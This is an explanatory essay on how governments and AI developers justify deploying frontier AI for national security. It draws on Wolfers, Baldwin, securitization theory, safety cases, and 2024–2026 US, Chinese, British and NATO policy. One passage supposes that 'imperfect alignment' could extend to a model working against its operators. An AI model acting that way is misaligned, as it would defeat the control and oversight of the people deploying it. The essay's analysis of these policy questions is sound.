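# Security justifications for deploying frontier AI systems

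## What a security justification claims, and what a safety case is

A security justification is an argument that deploying a system is right because the system protects someone or something against a threat. Governments and AI developers often make this argument for frontier AI systems. A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model near the current limit of capability, together with the tools and permissions its operator gives it. They usually make the argument on behalf of a state. National security here means protecting a state and its territory, institutions and freedom of action against threats. Other people argue on behalf of individuals, a society, or rival states taken together, and they often reach a different verdict on the same system.

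A military might build a general-purpose model into a decision support system, software that sifts incoming information and suggests courses of action to officers. Supporters say that adopting such systems quickly keeps the United States ahead of China and so protects the country. Critics say that the model fails in ways nobody can foresee, and that its failures will harm soldiers and civilians. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes both claims and argues against the supporters' claim. It also argues that hasty adoption would damage the US state itself, because adversaries could exploit the models' weaknesses. The dispute is therefore only partly between the state and the people in it, since both sides say they are protecting the United States but disagree about what endangers it.

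Five questions help to locate the point where two such positions part:

1. Whose security is at stake?
2. Against what threat?
3. Compared with what alternative to deployment?
4. Who judges?
5. On what evidence?

The referent of a security argument is the person, group, state or thing whose security is at stake. Human security is the usual term when the referent is individual people and the threats are to their survival, livelihood and dignity. Societal security is a society's ability to keep its identity and essential functions when it is under threat. Common security is the view that rival states can be secure only together, because what frightens one makes the other less safe.

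People tend to leave the alternative unstated. A supporter of the decision support system may be comparing it with having no AI while a rival has plenty. A critic may be comparing it with simpler software, or with the same system a year later, after more tests. Each can be right about their own comparison without addressing the other's. The judge might be the company that sells the model, the ministry that buys it, a legislature, or the people an error would harm. They do not all see the same evidence. Officers may know how the system behaves in exercises when outsiders do not, and nobody knows for certain what a rival will do.

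### What "national security" leaves open

The phrase "national security" does not answer these questions by itself. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, the Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952) warned that such popular formulas may let everyone "label whatever policy he favors with an attractive and possibly deceptive name". One of his examples was the debate over the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping project whose purpose was plainly economic. Its defenders spoke mainly of its value for military defence in wartime, some of its opponents replied that an enemy could easily attack it, and both arguments were legitimately about national security.

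Wolfers thought the phrase had some meaning, though *The concept of security* (Baldwin, 1997) points out that readers have often taken him to say it was empty. Whoever uses it puts the nation ahead of individuals, smaller groups and mankind as a whole, and usually has protection through power in mind. But the phrase doesn't specify which values the policy protects or how far it protects them.

Wolfers describes security as the protection of values that a nation has already acquired. Nearly every nation counts independence and territory among these values, and some add foreign investments, markets or distant regions of special interest. The list can keep growing, because a state that acquires a base to protect something it already had must then protect the base too. Wolfers remarked that this process, taken to its logical conclusion, stops only at world domination. Someone who argues that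 an AI system "protects national security" may therefore mean that it helps to prevent an invasion, or that it preserves a commercial and technological lead. A person could reasonably accept much more risk for one of these values than for the other.

"How far" matters as much, because security comes in degrees and no state can be absolutely secure. Baldwin cites an American general, Jacob Devers, who held that a country only half secure is not secure at all. Every policy would fail that standard. Each increase in security also requires sacrificing something else, such as money, welfare or liberty, and Wolfers expected diminishing returns, so that past some point the gain no longer makes up for the sacrifice. He concluded that a call for national security becomes meaningful only when it specifies the degree of security sought and the means of getting it in a given situation.

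Whether a country should spend its next dollar on security depends on how much security it already has and what a little more would cost. A common reply is that security must come first because nobody can enjoy anything else without it. Baldwin traces this reasoning to Thomas Hobbes, who described life without security as nasty, brutish and short. But the same reasoning applies to breathable air, drinking water and food, and the fact that they are indispensable doesn't mean a country should spend its next dollar on any one of them.

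Baldwin turned Wolfers's remarks into a list of what anyone who speaks of security can specify: for whom, for which values, how much, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. The questions about referent and threat come from this list, and one needs the means, cost and time to compare a deployment with its alternatives. Time is easy to overlook. Baldwin observes that a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect a householder from the neighbours in the short run, but befriending them may be better in the long run.

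Baldwin also changed Wolfers's definition of security slightly, from the absence of threats to acquired values to "a low probability of damage to acquired values". His reason was that a building code makes people more secure against earthquakes by reducing the number of houses that collapse, even though it doesn't make earthquakes less likely. By the same definition, if an officer acts on a wrong suggestion from an AI decision support system and a patrol dies, the damage counts as a loss of security even if no enemy did anything. Critics who say that a system endangers people are therefore also making a security claim, and the system's supporters cannot dismiss it as a separate subject.

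The evidence for a threat is harder to assess. Wolfers distinguished objective security, the absence of threats, from subjective security, the absence of fear, but added that nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively. After the First World War, the French demanded extra guarantees because of what they saw as an exceptional danger, while other powers suspected hysteria and wanted an objective assessment. One can sometimes tell in hindsight who exaggerated, but a government has to decide whether to deploy a system without hindsight. Any security justification therefore contains a judgement about the future that no test of the system can settle.

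### How a claim of threat takes hold

Baldwin noted that governments and others had used the concept of security over the previous fifty years to justify suspending civil liberties, making war and moving resources on a massive scale. The best-known explanation of why such appeals to security work is the theory of securitization, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998). Securitization means presenting an issue as a grave threat so that people accept measures outside the ordinary rules.

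Securitization begins when a speaker declares that something threatens the existence of a referent, such as a nation. This declaration is only an attempt, called a "securitizing move", and it succeeds if an audience accepts it. Exceptional measures that the audience would not otherwise have tolerated can then follow. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes securitization as moving an issue from one condition to another. Some issues are outside politics altogether, while others are political, and governments handle them through normal procedures and public debate. Securitization takes an issue out of those procedures.

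Suppose a ministry wants to use a new model. In ordinary politics, the legislature argues about the budget, the tests and who is liable for mistakes. If the minister says that a rival's lead threatens the nation's survival and that the testing rules must therefore be waived, he has made a securitizing move. If the legislature agrees, he can waive the rules without the usual debate.

Emergency measures need not follow. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* quotes the 1998 work as requiring only enough resonance to make such measures legitimate, so the first change is in what people will permit.

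The three scholars treat talk of security as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparisons to betting, giving a promise and naming a ship. The ship comparison is somewhat strained, because someone with the authority to name a ship can do so without convincing anyone, while a securitizing move needs an audience that comes to believe it. *WMD WMD WMD securitisation through ritualised incantation of ambiguous phrases* makes this objection, arguing that the 1998 account looks more like persuasion than promising.

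The audience is also the vaguest part of the theory, and Wæver has conceded that the term needs a better definition. *‘Securitization’ revisited* gives the example of Tony Blair, the British prime minister, who failed to win over public opinion before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but obtained the formal agreement of Parliament. Whether the audience accepted the threat therefore depends on whether "the audience" means the public or Parliament, which had the power to authorize the war. A government's defense of deploying an AI system raises similar questions about whose agreement it needs and whether the people who agree are the ones who will bear the risk.

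The theory describes how a claim of threat affects the people who hear it, whether or not the claim is true. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had a ready stock of weapons of mass destruction, but the invading forces found no such stock. Wolfers gives the opposite example, of a correct warning that met with reluctance. In the years before the Second World War, the strategy scholar Nicholas Spykman urged Americans to take military power more seriously, but the government and public were slow to see that they were no longer as safe as they had been. Finding out whether a rival's AI programme endangers a state therefore requires examining the programme itself.

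Writers on AI sometimes use "securitisation" more loosely. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht describes a spectrum with the internet near one end and the Manhattan Project near the other. AI moves toward the Manhattan Project end whenever decisions about it pass from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment. An army that buys a model under ordinary purchasing rules moves AI in that direction, even though nobody has declared an emergency or set aside a rule. Leicht worries that people who predict this shift help bring it about, and that many of them benefit from it: developers get a barrier against new competitors, contractors get steady business, and safety advocates get a hearing from a government that dislikes regulation.

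These motives are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they do not refute them. A firm can profit from a correct warning, and Leicht acknowledges that he may be wrong about how soon AI will matter for national security. His remark about secrecy raises a more troubling problem about evidence. Once AI is a security matter, a government can tell expert critics that they know nothing of the real, secret capabilities, and the critics cannot check whether this is true.

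### Safety cases and acceptable risk

A security justification gives a reason for using a system, but it does not establish that the system is safe enough to use. To establish that, engineers in many fields write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It consists of a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers have several notations for laying these out, but none is essential.

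A village council that wants to open a wooden footbridge might make a safety case for it. The claim is that the bridge is acceptably safe for up to twenty walkers at a time when the stream is below a mark on the bank. The argument is that the bridge could fail through overloading, rot or flood, and that the council has dealt with each. The evidence is a load test, an inspector's report on the timber and thirty years of flood records. If a farmer then asks to drive a tractor across, the council has to make a new case, however good the load test and the timber are, because the first case covered only walkers.

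Frontier AI systems present the same difficulty as the tractor, because a general-purpose model has no single use. Evidence that a model summarizes reports accurately supports a safety case for using it to summarize reports, but gives little support to a case for using the same model to propose targets. Khlaaf and West complain that developers and officials often fail to say precisely what application they intend, and when they don't, a safety case has no definite subject.

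The word "acceptably" implies a further choice about how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West describe this choice with two terms from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or an institution is willing to bear. A risk threshold is the measured level of risk above which someone must act. The villagers' risk tolerance may be a very slight chance that the bridge collapses. If the council resolves to close the bridge whenever the inspector puts the chance of collapse in the coming year above one in a million, it has set a risk threshold.

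A society can have a risk tolerance without writing down a threshold, but Starr wanted one written down. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper bound of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people normally accept in routine living, and a much lower design target of about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. An engineer can use such figures to judge whether a plant is safe enough. Khlaaf and West argue that no legislature or other public body has yet agreed on the tolerance from which a threshold for AI systems could follow, so a developer can produce a long and careful safety case and still leave open how safe is safe enough.

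A security justification can enter a safety case at this point. Suppose the footbridge is the village's only way out in a flood. The council then has a reason to open a weaker bridge than it would otherwise allow, because the alternative is to leave people stranded, but this doesn't make the bridge any stronger. In the same way, a rival's progress may be a reason to tolerate more risk from a decision support system if going without the system is also dangerous, but it doesn't help an officer judge how often the system is wrong.

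## The governments' case: military advantage depends on speed

US officials make the fullest case for tolerating that extra risk. Pete Hegseth heads the US defence department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In the department's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, he told its leaders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Officials rarely lay out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their documents, it is that rivals are adopting AI, early adopters learn faster, and a lost lead is hard to win back, so delay is itself a risk.

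The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive to the defence and intelligence agencies that President Trump signed on 5 June, asserts that competitors have continued to deploy AI for military and intelligence purposes with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. It names no country or system, but the general claim is easy to believe. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described "intelligent" warfare as being on the horizon, admitted that its forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and called for greater efforts to modernise them.

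Armies that adopt a model early learn faster because they find out things in daily use that they wouldn't learn from tests. Officers discover which tasks the model does well, engineers hear about its mistakes, and the army rewrites its procedures to suit. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to give operators tools, gather feedback within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. An army that completes ten such rounds while its rival completes one may end up with a much better system, even if both started with the same model.

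The claim that a lost lead is hard to recover rests on the same idea. A latecomer can buy or copy a model, but its officers will still have a year less experience with such systems. Hegseth also counts on data from two decades of American operations, which he says no other military can replicate. But the claim is the weakest part of the argument, because he also insists that the department cannot work with models that are months old. If models go out of date that quickly, so does some of what the early users learned, and a latecomer can start with the newest model.

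If all three claims hold, each month of waiting does some harm, and an official who asks for one more test should have to account for that harm. Pentagon officials have written this into their procedure for approving defences against drones. According to the announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, approvers must treat delays as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. The services may skip a repeat weapons safety review if the system, its configuration and its use are unchanged and there is no new risk. An engineer writing a safety case could accept that, because the evidence from the earlier review still applies.

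### Weighing delay against failure

That delay is a risk doesn't yet mean that a government should deploy, because a system that goes into service early may also fail more often. One can write the choice as a comparison. Deploy now if

**chance of harm from delay × size of that harm > added chance of failure × size of that harm**

The right-hand side includes only the added chance of failure from deploying sooner, because a system may still fail after more testing.

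In an example with invented numbers, an army can deploy a convoy-planning tool now or test it for six more months. There is a 2 per cent chance of a crisis during those months in which 50 soldiers would die because the army lacked the tool, so waiting would cause one death on average. Skipping the tests adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a failure that would kill five people, which would cause half a death on average. The army should therefore deploy now. If the tool instead chose targets and the same failure would kill twenty people, skipping the tests would cause two deaths on average, and the army should wait.

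The answer therefore depends on what the system is for. Hegseth gives the whole department one answer, that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how far a model does what its developers and users intend. He doesn't say how imperfect alignment may be, so the phrase could cover anything from a model that misreads an instruction to one that works against its operators.

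The length of the wait also matters. In September 2026, while American politicians and company heads were debating whether to slow AI development, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports. Disarmament means going without a weapon altogether, so the harm it would do shouldn't be counted against a six-month wait. Stanley also said that the US technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead. If he is right, a short wait is less risky than "disarmament" suggests, though a lead in the laboratories isn't the same as a lead in the armed forces.

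The case for speed also depends on the system working. If an army rushes a tool into service and then can't rely on it in a crisis, it still suffers the harm that avoiding delay was meant to prevent.

Officials assert most of these terms, and neither Hegseth's memorandum nor Trump's gives a number for any of the four. This is forgivable for the chance of harm from delay because, as Wolfers pointed out, nobody can measure the chance of a war next year. Better estimates may exist in secret, since Trump has ordered the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI, and both men refer to classified annexes. Officials describe the size of the harm from delay only in words such as "dominance" and "overmatch", which refer to the lead they want to keep but not to the consequences of losing part of it.

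Of the terms in the comparison, officials can best estimate the added chance of failure, because they can test the system. But Hegseth announced which side of the comparison was larger five months before Trump, in NSPM-11, ordered standard methods of testing and evaluation within 120 days and a test range for national security uses of AI.

The Pentagon is also short of people to manage the added chance of failure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the division that oversees the military's responsible use of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April. Officials said they were unlikely to fill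 the vacancies during a reorganisation. The auditors replied that filling them would help the department adopt AI faster. The auditors have a point, because a well-staffed office can find faults sooner and so reduce the added chance of failure without a long delay.

### The memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth acted on the argument for speed by ordering seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, a monthly progress report and a first demonstration to users within six months.

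| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms look for new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations, to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years |
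| Project Grant | Replacing "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Putting leading models in the hands of three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for the department's own office work |

Hegseth expects the same speed from Enterprise Agents and Agent Network, although a mistake that might produce a wrong form in Enterprise Agents might lead to a strike on the wrong building in Agent Network.

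The Department of War's AI office must set measures of "deployment velocity" and cycle time for all seven projects and report on them monthly. It must also arrange with suppliers for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, which the department must treat as a primary criterion when it buys models. Continued funding for each effort will depend largely on measures of how much people use a system and how it affects their missions, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The memorandum contains no matching measure of how often a system fails. Managers who must report on speed every month, but answer for failures only after they happen, have a reason to favour speed even when waiting would be better.

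Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting, and the authorizations that software needs before it can run on a military network. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any of the department's requirements that are not set by statute. Some of those requirements are surely wasteful, and an official who has waited a year for permission to install tested software has a fair complaint. Others may exist because somebody once got hurt. The memorandum's only guidance for telling them apart is that officials should approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

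This resembles the securitizing move of the minister who wants to waive the testing rules, except that the minister had to persuade a legislature. Hegseth is addressing subordinates about his own department's rules, so he can relax them without convincing anyone outside the department.

He also directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This language lets a government use a model for any purpose the law permits, without further limits set by the developer. It matters for speed because a developer's restriction might stop an operation at a bad moment. Trump gives this reason more fully in NSPM-11, which requires that no company be able to disable or degrade a system on which soldiers depend, or to change it materially without the government's approval. The worry is reasonable, but the instruction covers two different problems, a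 developer that can switch a system off during a battle and one that agreed in advance on what the system is for.

### The classified-network agreements and GenAI.mil

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run commercial AI on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which was added a few hours after the others (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use, was not among them. The networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7 on the Pentagon's scale for sensitive data, where Level 5 is the highest for unclassified information. The announcement, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and says the tools will help combine data, improve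 officers' grasp of a situation and support their decisions. The *Office of Senator Warren's Letter to DoD re AI contracts (2026)*, sent in July, questions how the department tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

The Department of War opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models, when about 80,000 people in the department were using AI. According to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the platform passed one million unique users within two months. The official count was over 1.3 million in May, and the department later reported over 1.6 million for the first six months.

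Those totals include everybody who has used the platform even once. In June, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). That would mean nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform was using it daily, so he was probably quoting the running total. By September Stanley was giving weekly figures. MeriTalk reports these as "up to" 2 million people, while Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports more than 2 million. The number of custom AI agents is also uncertain. The May announcement mentioned hundreds of thousands, whereas Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported more than 100,000 in July.

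Michael said that before GenAI.mil people hadn't known where to find AI tools or what the rules allowed, and even the cautious figures for new users suggest that this had held many of them back. But wider use doesn't show that the country is safer. Early users praised the platform for writing memos, slides and award packages, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, but some doubted that it would do much for fighting. The department says that staff have cut many tasks from months to days, without naming the tasks. It had also published no error rates or accuracy measures for the platform, as Constantin (2026) noted in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. This may not matter much for drafting memos, but the available figures would be a poor argument for using similar models to help choose targets.

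New models have also arrived more slowly than Hegseth wanted. He announced in January that xAI's Grok would join the platform, and the partnership with OpenAI followed in February. Both companies' models went live on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

### How policy changed from 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration had made a milder version of the argument for speed, mainly in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024. In it, President Biden warned that the United States risked losing ground to competitors if it did not adopt AI with "responsible speed". The document's full title also promised to foster the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of AI, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum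 on AI Explained* traces the memorandum to a 2023 executive order on safe AI. A companion framework banned some uses, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments and tests for others. Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance when he signed NSPM-11.

Officials had begun to change their vocabulary well before that. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for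 censorship and regulation. Wolfers had given the same warning about the phrase, but Lutnick directed it at the advocates of caution. Both bodies narrowed their focus but continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to preserve US military pre-eminence, and for that AI to be secure and reliable. Hegseth cited the plan as authority for his January memorandum. Around the time of the plan's release, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $800 million to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

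Commentators disagree about whether NSPM-11 continued in this direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers it alongside an executive order on AI security from the same week and concludes that the administration is becoming more careful. Parts of the text support each reading. Trump wants the most advanced models available "without delay", and he blames earlier administrations' bureaucracy for slow adoption. He also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and holds commanders responsible for lawful use. He told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days.

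Trump's policy puts more emphasis on speed than NSM-25 did, but slightly less than Hegseth's January memorandum, because it makes testing a condition of use, while Hegseth had listed testing among the blockers. How officials reconcile the two positions will depend on what the board waives.

### China, Britain and NATO

China's leaders define security more broadly. In April 2014 Xi Jinping introduced what official translations call a "holistic" concept of national security, and the National Security Law of 2015 put it into law. Article 3 names the people's security as the purpose, political security as the basis and economic security as the foundation, with military, cultural and societal security as safeguards. Xi's original list had eleven fields. Official lists have since grown to about twenty, including AI. Wolfers expected this kind of growth in the values a state decides to protect.

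Although this sounds closer to human security than anything in the Pentagon's documents, political security means above all the rule of the Communist Party, and the same law puts national security work under the Party's leadership. The state therefore acts in the people's name, but the Party decides what endangers them. A citizen who thought a surveillance system made her less secure could not use the concept to stop it. American officials also claim to speak for the people, and Hegseth doesn't ask the public what risk it would accept, but Congress and the courts can overrule him.

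China's position on military AI is in tension with its own modernisation. In December 2021, its diplomats submitted a paper to a United Nations conference urging major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Two years earlier, the government had called for faster modernisation because its forces were behind. American officials call for speed because they are ahead and want to stay there. Neither position is absurd, but an argument for speed that applies whether a country is ahead or behind can't by itself establish when either has gone fast enough.

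Britain and NATO also want to acquire military technology faster. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the British government accepted targets of two years for signing contracts for major equipment, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. In the same month, NATO's members agreed to adopt new technology within 24 months as a general rule. These periods are longer than Hegseth's 30 days, but they cover whole purchases, while his limit covers a new version of a model.

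The larger difference is in how these governments treat restrictions. The British defence ministry published its AI strategy in 2022 alongside a policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, whose principles include human responsibility, an understanding of how systems work, and reliability. NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. One of them, governability, requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A British or NATO official can still decide that delay is the greater danger in a particular case, but only for a system that meets these conditions.

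## The developers' case: democratic states should hold the lead

Several companies that supply the Pentagon also warn that the technology they are building could do enormous harm. They justify building it by arguing that someone will build powerful AI whatever any one company does, and that it matters a great deal which states lead. They conclude that a careful developer should build it and supply it to democratic states.

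Each claim could be false even if the others were true. If nobody else were about to build such systems, a worried company could stop. If every state would use them in much the same way, the company would have no reason to prefer the Pentagon to another customer. Someone could accept both of those claims and still doubt that a particular company is careful, or that its involvement improves anything.

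Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the argument at the greatest length. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia have made shorter versions. The companies disagree about what a government may do with the models and whether everyone else may have them.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He thinks it could be one or two years away but may take longer. His main evidence is the "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. He thinks that stopping AI development is impossible, but that democracies can gain time by keeping advanced chips from their rivals.

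The scaling laws are a reason to think that a company that spends enough can build such a system, but whether companies will keep spending, and how fast, depends on investors and governments. Amodei's proposals assume that people have some control over the pace. He calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck, and in September 2026 he urged AI companies to coordinate on how fast they advance. His claim is therefore more convincing if it means that no single company can prevent powerful AI than if it means that nobody can.

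The weaker claim is enough for a company deciding alone, but it leaves out timing. If the leading company gives up and the next one needs six months to catch up, the system still arrives, but testers and legislators have six more months to prepare. Amodei reports that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code and is speeding up its work on new models, so Anthropic may well be making new systems arrive sooner. He could reply that six months would be a disaster if the next company in line were in China. That reply is good, but it depends on the claim that it matters which states lead.

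### Why the leading state matters

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and that better propaganda and surveillance would, if anything, help autocrats. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds quickly and keeps key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

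His 2026 essay explains more fully why an autocracy's lead would be so dangerous. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what people will do to one another. A dictator with powerful AI would not face those limits. A lead could also grow by itself, because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the country that builds powerful AI first may be very hard to catch.

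Hegseth also believes that a lost lead is hard to recover, but he expects armies to learn by using models, while Amodei expects laboratories to pull ahead by using models to build better ones. If Amodei is right, a country could adopt AI slowly in its armed forces and still hold the most important lead, which is in building models. His argument therefore supports fast work at Anthropic more than fast deployment at the Pentagon, although he also wants democracies to outmatch autocracies militarily.

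Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a country with much better AI, because powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He admits that these attacks may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. He also argues that other countries would need AI of similar power to defend themselves adequately against such a country's drones and propaganda.

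The physicist Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. One difficulty is that the coalition Amodei describes would seek military superiority over rival governments, which gives any rival that hears of the plan a reason to speed up its own AI development.

The developers' argument also covers more people than Hegseth's. Amodei says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the Chinese Communist Party, so he is defending political freedom in China as well as the security of the United States. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says that its duty is to all of humanity, but that it expects to work mainly with the United States and its allies because a shift in power towards authoritarian states would threaten human rights.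 Anthropic and OpenAI both want to protect people by strengthening certain states, which works only if those states don't use the same systems against the people they are supposed to protect.

### Democratic states and undemocratic uses

A democratic government can still use a model to track its critics. Amodei gave this problem little space in 2024. In his 2026 list of the actors he worries about, democracies with advanced AI come second, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies themselves. Democracies have safeguards against using soldiers and spies on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round these safeguards. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

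His answer is to restrict how democracies use AI as well as who has it. They should use it for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He sees legitimate uses for fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy in defending democracies, but asks for great caution and oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

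The formula is an imprecise test, because applying it requires already knowing which features of autocracy are objectionable. Democracies and autocracies both want to find enemy tanks, for example, and that resemblance is not a problem. Amodei's list of uses is more helpful. The list is also stricter than the law. He thinks the US government could probably record every public conversation without violating the Constitution, and that AI could then sort citizens by their loyalty.

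OpenAI has changed its limits considerably. On 24 October 2024, the day Biden issued NSM-25, OpenAI (2024) said that democracies should continue to lead. Its usage policies at the time barred everyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and the company's examples of government work included cyber defence and paperwork at the US aid agency. Its current principles, published in July 2026, rule out mass domestic surveillance, decisions about force without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They don't rule out targeting or offensive operations. A person doesn't have to approve every action if people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use.

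OpenAI explains that the same operation can count as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context. This is often true, but outsiders can check a ban on developing weapons more easily than a requirement of "appropriate" judgement. OpenAI also accepts that some important American partners may not be democracies. Strategic alignment may count in such a partner's favour but should not be decisive, and the company will also consider human rights and oversight. These principles therefore allow OpenAI to work with a non-democratic government or refuse a democratic one.

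OpenAI's best reply to the objection is that it also wants to strengthen the people who oversee the government. Under its principles, it should not deploy powerful systems where nobody suitable can oversee their use. In August 2026, it promised oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). The bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings. The sum is small compared with the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI developers. The reply also depends on there being enough overseers to train, and the Pentagon's division for responsible AI was short of staff.

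### Why this developer should build it

Even if democracies should lead, it doesn't follow that any particular company should help them. Tegmark describes people in AI safety who argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is inevitable, so it is better if their own company or other in-group builds it. Any in-group can make this argument. OpenAI and Google can make it about each other, and a Chinese laboratory can make it about both. If they all act on it, each can point to the others as proof that someone would have built the technology anyway.

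The developers can reply that their argument depends on facts about governments, not just on a preference for their own side. OpenAI wants accountable democratic institutions to decide how governments use AI, and contrasts those institutions with regimes that do not answer to their populations. A Chinese laboratory could copy the argument only by falsely claiming that voters can remove its government.

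The case for a democratic lead is a good answer to competition from a Chinese laboratory, but it doesn't explain why an American company should take part when other American companies are ready to supply the same government. To justify taking part, the company must show that it is more careful than they are, which outsiders can partly check by looking at what it has refused to do. In February 2026, Google left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, by September, officials expected to move all their classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. A company that gives up business probably means what it says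 about its limits, although this is no evidence that its models are safer.

The same episode supports the developers' claim that one company's refusal changes little. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon lost tools that some of its staff considered the best available, but it found other suppliers. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that newer suppliers said the military could bring their models onto secret and top-secret systems in under three months, compared with 18 months or more before.

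Google's history shows how the argument can lead a company to loosen its limits. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. After employees protested and several resigned, the company decided not to renew the work, as Fortune (2026) recounts. It also pledged never to build AI for weapons or surveillance, according to the newsletter Memorandum (2026).

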